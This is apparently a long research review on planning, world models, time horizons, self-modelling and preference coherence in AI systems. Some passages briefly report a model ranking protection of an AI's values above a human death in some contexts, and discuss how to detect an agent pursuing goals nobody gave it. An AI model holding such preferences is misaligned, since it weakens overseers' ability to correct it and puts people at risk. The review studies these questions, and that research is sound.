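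A model may take a wrong turn because it plans badly or because it plans well from an inaccurate representation of the grid. Arghal and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the grid inside GPT-OSS-20B. The model writes out its reasoning before it picks a move, so they recorded its internal activity just before it started reasoning and again just before it answered.

A small neural network probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy from the model's activity before it began reasoning. A simpler linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers, reached 39% on grids where the neural network reached 76%. The decoded maps were blurry, with several squares around the goal's true position marked as the goal, and they often missed walls. Even on the largest grids, though, the best guess for the model's or the goal's position was off by less than two squares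 on average.

Arghal and colleagues used these maps to judge the mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. A driver with an outdated map can make the same kind of mistake by choosing the best route to a bridge that has closed.

That figure probably overstates the model's performance. There are only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes be right on a slightly different map by chance. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map, so the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid.

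Another probe predicted up to ten of the model's next moves at once. It got the first move right 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing. It was much less accurate on longer sequences. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. However, routes often continue in a straight line, so a probe that had learned only that pattern would also beat guessing.

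Reasoning seemed to change what the model represented. After reasoning, the next move was easier to decode, but the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, and sequences of five or more moves became harder to decode. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the layout of the grid toward the immediate decision. The model may still represent the map in a form that the probe can't decode.

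Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that the probes decoded. They took pairs of 7-by-7 grids with different best moves and copied internal activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers did change it, but only at the squares of the grid or immediately before the answer. Copying all the layers at the squares is close to giving the model the other grid, and doing so just before the answer is close to replacing the answer. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the model forms a plan in between that guides its moves.

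### Plans that change behaviour

Stronger evidence comes from two studies in which researchers altered a decoded plan and the behaviour changed to match. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves.

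Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together the predictions trace out routes for the player and the boxes. The network formed these routes before acting on them and revised them as it continued computing. It extended them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and dropped routes that would not work. When Bush and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers to encode a longer route, the network often took it even though a shorter one was available.

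This complicates the usual view that model-free learning amounts to habit. The training method only rewarded successful moves, but a network that looks ahead collects more reward in a game where early mistakes are permanent. We therefore can't infer from the name of a training method whether the trained system plans.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report something similar in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Patterns of activity that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model had written the first word of the second line, rather than only at the end of the line, where the rhyme goes. It then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit".

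When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", which doesn't rhyme. The planned final word had influenced the words before it.

Both systems choose early steps for the sake of later ones, and the interventions make coincidence an unlikely explanation. But Claude's plan extends only to the end of a line of verse and concerns only its own text, and the Sokoban network can plan in only one kind of puzzle. Neither study measured how often a language model plans like this during ordinary work.

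### What a capable agent has to know

A system's behavior alone may reveal something about its internal model. Richens and colleagues (2025) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. Their proof also gives a method for extracting this knowledge from the agent's choices.

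Suppose a lever turns on a light 70% of the time. An experimenter has an agent pull it ten times and lets it choose between two goals, having the light come on at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. When $k$ is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with about a 65% chance of success. When $k$ is 7, "at most 7" is better, with about a 62% chance. An agent that chooses well will therefore switch from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" as $k$ goes from 6 to 7, and the experimenter can infer that it treats the lever as working roughly 70% of the time. An agent whose estimate was badly wrong would switch at a different $k$ and fail more often.

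The general result allows for imperfect agents. Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ stages, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action has a certain effect and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate extracted from the agent, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the lever, with $\delta$ at 0.1, the estimate must be within about 0.10 of the truth for goals of up to 51 stages, and within about 0.01 for goals of up to 5,001 stages. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. There is no such guarantee for agents that succeed only at single-stage goals.

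The theorem suggests that a system can't be generally competent at long tasks without containing information about consequences. But it doesn't establish that the agent uses this information when it acts. An enormous table that listed the right move for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, because an observer could work out the probabilities from the table. The theorem also applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals, so it doesn't cover DQN playing one game for points. It assumes that the agent can see the complete state of an environment whose rules never change, which is rarely true of a language model on the internet.

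### How long a task can AI systems finish?

Most information about how language models handle long sequences of actions comes from a simpler measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mainly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A model's "50% time horizon" is the human completion time of tasks that it finishes half the time. The usual calculation fits a curve like this one:

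$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the reliability required. If $b$ is 0.6, the tasks that a model finishes 80% of the time are a tenth as long as those it finishes half the time.

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimate of how fast horizons had been doubling since 2024 from every 109 days to every 89 days. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The test had too few tasks that were hard enough, so the true figure could have been anywhere between 5.3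 and 66 hours.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

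Equal ratios between time horizons may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

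METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, although the best models had improved over the past year.

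OpenAI has measured its agents on the work that its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often they finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
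| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate also varied by type of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures undermine the benchmark. He puts the frontier horizon implied by benchmark scores at 26.7 hours for an 80% success rate in September 2026. This is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data.

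Some of this gap arises because the two sources measure different things. Naam extrapolated the 26.7-hour figure from a general index of AI ability. The benchmark also favours tasks that a computer can check, while researchers' requests are often vague or depend on knowledge of the company's systems. Researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents get better, which would hold down the success rate. Still, OpenAI's figures are the better guide to what an agent can do in an office. Both sources indicate that agents can finish longer tasks than they could a few months earlier.

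### Why long tasks don't show long-term goals

A horizon of 12 hours measures how long a person would need for a task, not how far ahead the system looks. The model may take a few minutes, and its actions need not depend on anything that happens after that.

A task can also be long without requiring foresight. Suppose a company asks an agent to update 500 files, each of which would take a programmer two minutes. The whole job would take the programmer nearly 17 hours, but an agent could do it one file at a time, without considering anything beyond the current file. Debugging is less repetitive, but an agent can make a lot of progress by fixing each error as it appears. Such jobs require persistence and a low rate of mistakes.

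A short action can also serve a long-term goal. Signing a 30-year mortgage takes a moment, but some people do it after thinking carefully about their old age. An AI whose goals extended to next year might reveal this in a single short action, such as saving a password it had no use for today.

Ngo's trait of scale concerns whether distant outcomes affect what a system does now. To test for it, an experimenter would have to change a distant outcome and keep the near ones the same. For example, an agent could choose between two database designs that take equally long to build and work equally well today. In some trials, the documents it reads say that one design will fail in three years. If this warning never changes the agent's choice, distant failures probably don't influence it in such cases. If the agent avoids that design, it is sensitive to an outcome three years away, but it may only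 be doing what a client would want from a good engineer.

The experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by telling the agent that the client will delete the database next week. An agent that serves the client should then show no preference between the designs. If the agent still gave something up to protect the database, it would have a goal that nobody gave it.

The blocks-world results show that carrying out a long task can be very different from exercising foresight. Careful measurement helps only later, when the tower is built, and the models did not measure thoroughly. They did better at building, which came at the end. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether the models become less impatient as the end approaches. If so, some of them were discounting an outcome only a few dozen actions away.

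The ability to work on long tasks removes one obstacle to pursuing long-term goals, since a system that loses track of its work after an hour could hardly carry out a plan that takes a year. Training on long tasks may also favour systems that care about later results, because it rewards early actions for results that arrive much later. But the reward normally depends only on what has happened by the time someone scores the task, so any concern for what happens afterwards would have to come from somewhere else.

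## Do AI systems model themselves?

A system that carries out a long plan also has to allow for facts about itself, such as how much it can remember. Ngo's self-awareness trait covers the understanding that one is part of the world, but self-modelling has at least five parts, and a system can have some without the others. A robot that carries medicines around a hospital might need all of them:

| Part of self-modelling | What it covers for the hospital robot |
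|---|---|
| Representing its body or outputs as part of the world | It is 70 cm wide and blocks the corridor when it stops |
| Knowing its abilities | It can't climb the ramp with a full load |
| Predicting its own behaviour | It will turn back to recharge when its battery runs low |
| Knowing its situation | Today is a test run and the boxes are empty |
| Reporting its internal states | It can tell a nurse that it isn't sure where it is |

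Planning requires very little self-modeling. A planner has to predict the result of each action, but it need not represent itself as an object. A chess program computes the position after each move without representing the computer it runs on. The hospital robot needs more self-modeling because its body affects which routes it can take. If it planned as though it were a point on the map, it would try to drive through gaps that are too narrow.

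Knowing its own abilities matters to a robot because a planner weighs outcomes by how likely they are, and the chance of reaching a ward by the ramp depends on the robot's motor. Predicting its own behaviour matters when a plan includes choices it hasn't made yet. If the robot will turn back halfway to recharge, a schedule that ignores this will be wrong. Knowing its situation matters only when the situation affects the outcome, such as when nobody is waiting for the boxes.

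The robot can plan without reporting its internal states. It should slow down when its estimate of its position is uncertain, but it can do that without reporting the uncertainty. Reports matter more to the people who supervise a system, and they may also matter for Dung's requirement that a system reflect on its reasons.

### What does a mirror test show?

Gordon Gallup's *Chimpanzees: Self-Recognition* (1970) introduced the best-known test of whether an animal recognises its own body. Gallup gave four young chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but within a few days they used it to inspect parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put odourless red dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. When they woke, they hardly touched the marks until he returned the mirror, and then they touched them repeatedly.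 Marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror did not do this, and neither did marked monkeys that had seen one before.

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, has since made the mark test harder to interpret. It eats parasites off larger fish, so it is good at spotting odd marks on skin and has a reason to respond to them. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* points out that the wrasse usually responds to a parasite by biting it. A wrasse that took its reflection for another fish should therefore bite the mirror, which would count as failing. To pass, it has to scrape its own throat on the floor of the tank.

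*Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* questioned whether the first wrasse experiment showed self-recognition. The fish had done strange things in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down, but the claim that they were testing whether the reflection moved with them was speculative. It was also hard to tell whether the fish were looking at themselves.

Later experiments answered some of these doubts. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, gave 14 new fish a brown mark on the throat. All 14 scraped it, but only when there was a mirror. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, all ten fish passed, and none scraped its throat until it had both a mark and a mirror. Fish that had passed attacked photographs of strangers but not photographs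 of their own faces. A photograph doesn't move when the fish does, so they must have remembered what they look like.

Kohda and colleagues acknowledge that conservative researchers still accept only great apes as convincing cases of self-recognition in the mirror test. The wrasse evidence now looks good enough to show that the fish connects the reflection with its own body. Saying that the fish has thoughts about itself is a much bigger step, and the same is true of the chimpanzees. Failing the test shows even less, because the result can depend on the colour of the mark. Blue and green marks did not make the wrasse scrape, presumably because they don't look like parasites, so the same fish would have failed if the researchers had used only those colours.

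### A robot that worked out its own shape

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, describes a four-legged robot that learned about its body by moving it. The robot started with a list of its parts but no information about how they fitted together. It had eight motorised joints, with sensors for the angle of each joint and the tilt of its body.

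The robot made a random movement, recorded the tilt, and generated several models of its body that would explain the readings. It then looked for a movement for which these models predicted different tilts. For example, if one model put a leg at the front and another put it at the side, they would predict different tilts when that leg moved, so the measured tilt would count against one of them. After sixteen movements, the robot used its best model to simulate ways of walking, then tried the most promising one.

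The researchers then removed part of a leg. Nobody told the robot what had changed, but its readings no longer matched its model. It revised the model and worked out a new way to walk.

This robot had no camera, so it would have failed any mirror test. Yet it used its self-model to plan, an ability mirror tests don't measure. The self-model clearly came from the robot's own body, since damage to the body changed the model. Language models are harder to assess because their training data contains so much text about systems like them.

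### Do language models know what they are?

In quick experiments reported in *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (December 2026) asked recent OpenAI and Anthropic models which model they were, without the background instructions that normally tell them. The models correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier or version. They were also bad at estimating their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of general capability.

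A model's ignorance of its version number is weak evidence against self-modelling, since people can't discover their own names by introspection either. The models' estimates of their own abilities are more informative. They barely changed these estimates, even though they had practised a huge number of difficult tasks in training and Variengien let them search the web and run code to test themselves. The changes they did make came mostly from working out when their training data ended and assuming they were a model released after that date. Variengien suspects that models learn what they are like more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour.

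### The second-model test

Suppose a language model correctly predicts that it would refuse a certain request. It might have some access to its own workings, or it might have learned from its training text that AI systems usually refuse such requests. To separate these explanations, researchers train a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, it probably has information that the records don't contain.

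Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test with questions about hypothetical behaviour. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's answer would be if the model had to complete a sentence. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of Llama's. They then tested both on tasks neither had seen in training, and repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

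| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The advantage went both ways, so a difference in capability alone doesn't explain it. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it to make new predictions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

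Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models couldn't predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Self-simulation is a fairly modest kind of self-knowledge, because the model would only be doing what it normally does and then using the result, but it could be enough for planning.

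Llama's advantage in predicting its own behavior disappeared when it had to predict whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user. Its predictions were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were 76.5% accurate.

### When the second model is too different

A weakness of the second-model test is that Llama may predict Llama better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o works differently, just as people may predict their siblings better than strangers can. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) addressed this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by testing 21 open models, some of which were nearly identical. A few differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

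Song and colleagues gave the models pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. A model's direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities it assigns to the two sentences:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

If a model finds "The cats sleep" ten times as probable as "The cats sleeps", its direct preference is ln 10, or about 2.3. Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better English, and calculated a stated preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its possible answers. For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they measured how well A's stated preferences tracked B's direct ones. Their analysis amounts to fitting

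$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,[A = B]$$

where the last bracket is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Introspection would make $\beta_2$ positive, because a model would track its own preferences better than similarity alone predicts. Song and colleagues found no such effect. A model's statements fitted a near-twin about as well as they fitted the model itself.

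This weakens any result that depends on comparing very different models, though it doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models were trained to predict themselves and answered different questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations did from models in other families that had given the same answers. The advantage could therefore come from traits that models in the same family share.

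### Newer tests of self-prediction

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, repeated the second-model test on more natural behaviour. They looked for odd mistakes and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, the model Gemma 3 gave a wrong description in 26 of 30 responses when describing what a short function called randomNum(max, min) would return. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

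They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Each model was trained on 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Karvonen and colleagues note that an earlier team found such an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, and they are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or models may need more training data to show it on varied questions.

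Training may also matter less than what models already believe about AI. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as lie under pressure or misuse a tool, then measured what they did. Across nine evaluations, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Asking about capable AI agents in general worked just as well. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another negative result, in which models were no better at guessing their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choices are) than at guessing other models'.

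### Learned tendencies

General beliefs about AI can't explain everything that models report about themselves. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of choosing riskier options, none of which described the choices as risky. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model used words such as "bold". Models trained to write insecure code also reported that their code was insecure. They would not have learned this from text about typical AI systems, since most of those systems don't have these tendencies.

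The second-model test is hard to apply here, because training another model on the same examples would give it the same tendencies. An outsider could still infer from the examples that the model takes risks, so the model's self-description contains nothing that an observer with the data couldn't work out. The model may have produced that description without examining itself, because training could have given it a generally bold character that affects both its choices and its self-descriptions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) cites evidence that fits this explanation, showing that a single pattern of internal activity can produce this kind of self-report.

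### Inserting thoughts

Reports of internal states need a different control, because the text a model reads may reveal the answer. In some experiments, researchers calculated labels from a model's internal activity and asked the model to predict them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a simple classifier given only the input could predict these labels as well as the model could. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

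Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing a model's activity without changing the text. Anthropic first released this work in 2025. Lindsey recorded Claude's activity when it read "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern $v$ for the concept. He then added a multiple of the pattern to the model's activity $h$ at one layer:

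$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model noticed one. To succeed, the model had to say it noticed one before mentioning the concept, then name the concept correctly. If it mentioned the concept first, it might only have noticed what it was writing. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions.

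Lindsey also tested whether models recognise their own outputs. He put the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it made no sense, and Claude later called it an accident. When he also injected the activity pattern for "bread" beforehand, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so Claude must have used something about its earlier internal activity.

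A second model reading the same text would have no way to detect an injection, so these results can't come from text about similar systems. It is less clear what the model detects. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the concept was. At one of the better settings, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect something odd and then make up what it is, as people sometimes invent explanations for their own behaviour.

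Singh and colleagues doubted even that the models were detecting a change to their internal activity. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts, and still couldn't tell prompt manipulation from injection when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could follow a simple rule and report an injection whenever activity exceeded some threshold. Such a system would be right much of the time without representing anything about its own thoughts.

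Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that some injected disturbances are very easy to detect. They disturbed a model's activity during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. After its basic training, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple probe could find the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time before the model had any training, and 98.3% of the time early in training, when the model was still guessing. So the model had to learn to report the disturbance, but the information was easy to extract, and the model needn't have a general ability to inspect its own workings to find it.

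Noticing an injection without a hint that one has occurred seems harder. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models can't do it after basic training alone, and that the ability appears with further training on which responses to prefer.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He found that other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection. But he couldn't test the models most likely to introspect, because only the companies that built them can change their internal activity.

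## How coherent are the goals of AI systems, animals and groups?

Researchers mostly study a language model's choices to judge whether its goals are coherent, because its description of itself is weak evidence of what it wants. They use "coherence" in at least three senses. A system's preferences are *consistent* if they never form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its goal is *stable* if it pursues the same one in different situations and at different times. The system is *unified* if its parts work toward one plan.

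A system can have one kind of coherence without the others. Someone might rank every possible purchase consistently on Monday and again on Friday, after payday, but in a quite different order. A couple may share a stable goal of saving money and still waste some because they both buy the week's groceries without telling each other.

A group can even have circular preferences when none of its members do. Suppose three partners in a firm are choosing an office:

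| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Centre | Station | Suburbs |
| Ben | Station | Suburbs | Centre |
| Carla | Suburbs | Centre | Station |

Two of the three prefer the centre to the station, two prefer the station to the suburbs, and two prefer the suburbs to the centre. If the firm starts in the centre and pays $1,000 to move whenever a majority prefers another office, it will move to the suburbs, then to the station, then back to the centre, spending $3,000 in total.

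### What do the coherence theorems prove?

Losses like the firm's are the basis for the claim that capable systems will maximise expected utility. Shah objected that this would tell us nothing about their goals, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. To support the claim, AI safety researchers often cite theorems that supposedly prove that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists.

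Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms, which Thornley lists as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It doesn't imply that an agent who violates one of them will lose anything. The firm's losses come from its circular preferences, which violate transitivity. Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to value them exactly equally, and it is much easier to violate without loss.

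For example, someone may have no preference between a job in Paris and one in Tokyo, and still have none if the Paris job comes with a $1,000 bonus. If they valued the two jobs equally, the bonus would make them prefer Paris. This person might give up the Paris job and its bonus for the Tokyo job, then give up the Tokyo job for the Paris job without the bonus, and lose $1,000. But they can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. They would then keep the Tokyo job, even though they don't prefer it to the Paris job.

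The best reply is that this rule gradually fills in the missing preferences. The person who gave up the Paris job with the bonus now refuses the ordinary Paris job, just as someone who preferred Tokyo would. After enough such choices, they may behave much like someone with complete preferences. This reply seems right for agents that face many related choices, although their final ranking depends partly on the order in which the options came up. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems* also thought that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness.

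Other defenders say that a coherence theorem need only link avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to having some kind of consistency. Such theorems exist, and they fit Grace's view that the losses from such behaviour put some pressure on a system or its makers to remove inconsistencies. But they concern only whether preferences are consistent. Even if the defenders are entirely right, the theorems don't show that a capable system keeps the same goal from week to week, or that all its parts serve that goal.

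### Do language models have utility functions?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. They asked each question several times and in both orders to estimate how often a model would pick each event.

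They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. In their model, the value of each outcome varies randomly around an average $\mu$ with a spread $\sigma$, so the chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the language model should pick $x$ about 76% of the time.

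The preferences of more capable models fitted this formula better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

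Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. For each country, they fitted the curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the value the model placed on saving $N$ lives, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such figures are very sensitive to the fit. If $a$ is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. If $b_1 - b_2$ is 2.3, the rate is about 10 when $a$ is 1 and about 100 when $a$ is 0.5.

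The format of the questions also affects the preferences a model expresses. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, let GPT-4o answer on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle for every pair drawn from 11 countries. When they removed that option, it favoured some countries again. The forced choice may therefore have produced a ranking where the model had no preference. But the neutral answer isn't necessarily more revealing, because a model may have learned that it is the acceptable thing to say. An agent that has to allocate scarce medicine also can't always choose "no preference".

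Studies of newer models have confirmed that their choices are consistent overall. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and used them to correctly predict 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing between investment portfolios showed few or no circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, although models from different companies preferred different portfolios.

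It is less clear that these preferences are stable across contexts. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the amount of money the models treated as equal to one human life typically varied by a factor of 1.9. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values or design above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

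The models may have been choosing what a typical author of each text would choose, much as a speechwriter can argue for a client's priorities without sharing them. Trhlik and colleagues didn't distinguish this from a change in the models' own preferences. The difference may not matter much for predicting what a model will do in a particular job.

### Several rankings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether the remaining inconsistencies in seven models could be random noise around a single ranking. If the noise is the same for every option, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than expected by chance, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

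This doesn't by itself refute the earlier fits, because Mazeika and colleagues allowed the noise to differ between outcomes. But a true circle conflicts with their formula, under which $x$ beats $y$ more than half the time only if $x$ has the higher average. Chawla and colleagues found such a circle in GPT-OSS 20B when they asked whom a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

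They suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings, and that different answers may come from different rankings. Training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, so the combined answers can form a circle, as the partners' votes did. To explain the choices about the car, they needed the equivalent of about one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, 2.6 for human respondents and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But they also needed about 4.9 rankings to explain how OLMo 3 7B judged which of two American cities had more people. City populations are matters of fact, so some of these rankings may reflect patchy knowledge.

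Inconsistency also causes trouble when a model has to represent someone else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate how much a described person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model estimates the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that the second would have to be $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. The models' answers to the two kinds of question disagreed so much that no single set of dollar values could fit both. An assistant that shops for its user could therefore buy different things depending on how its software phrases the question.

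### Do these preferences motivate anything?

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer compared the entries. Excluding ties, work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

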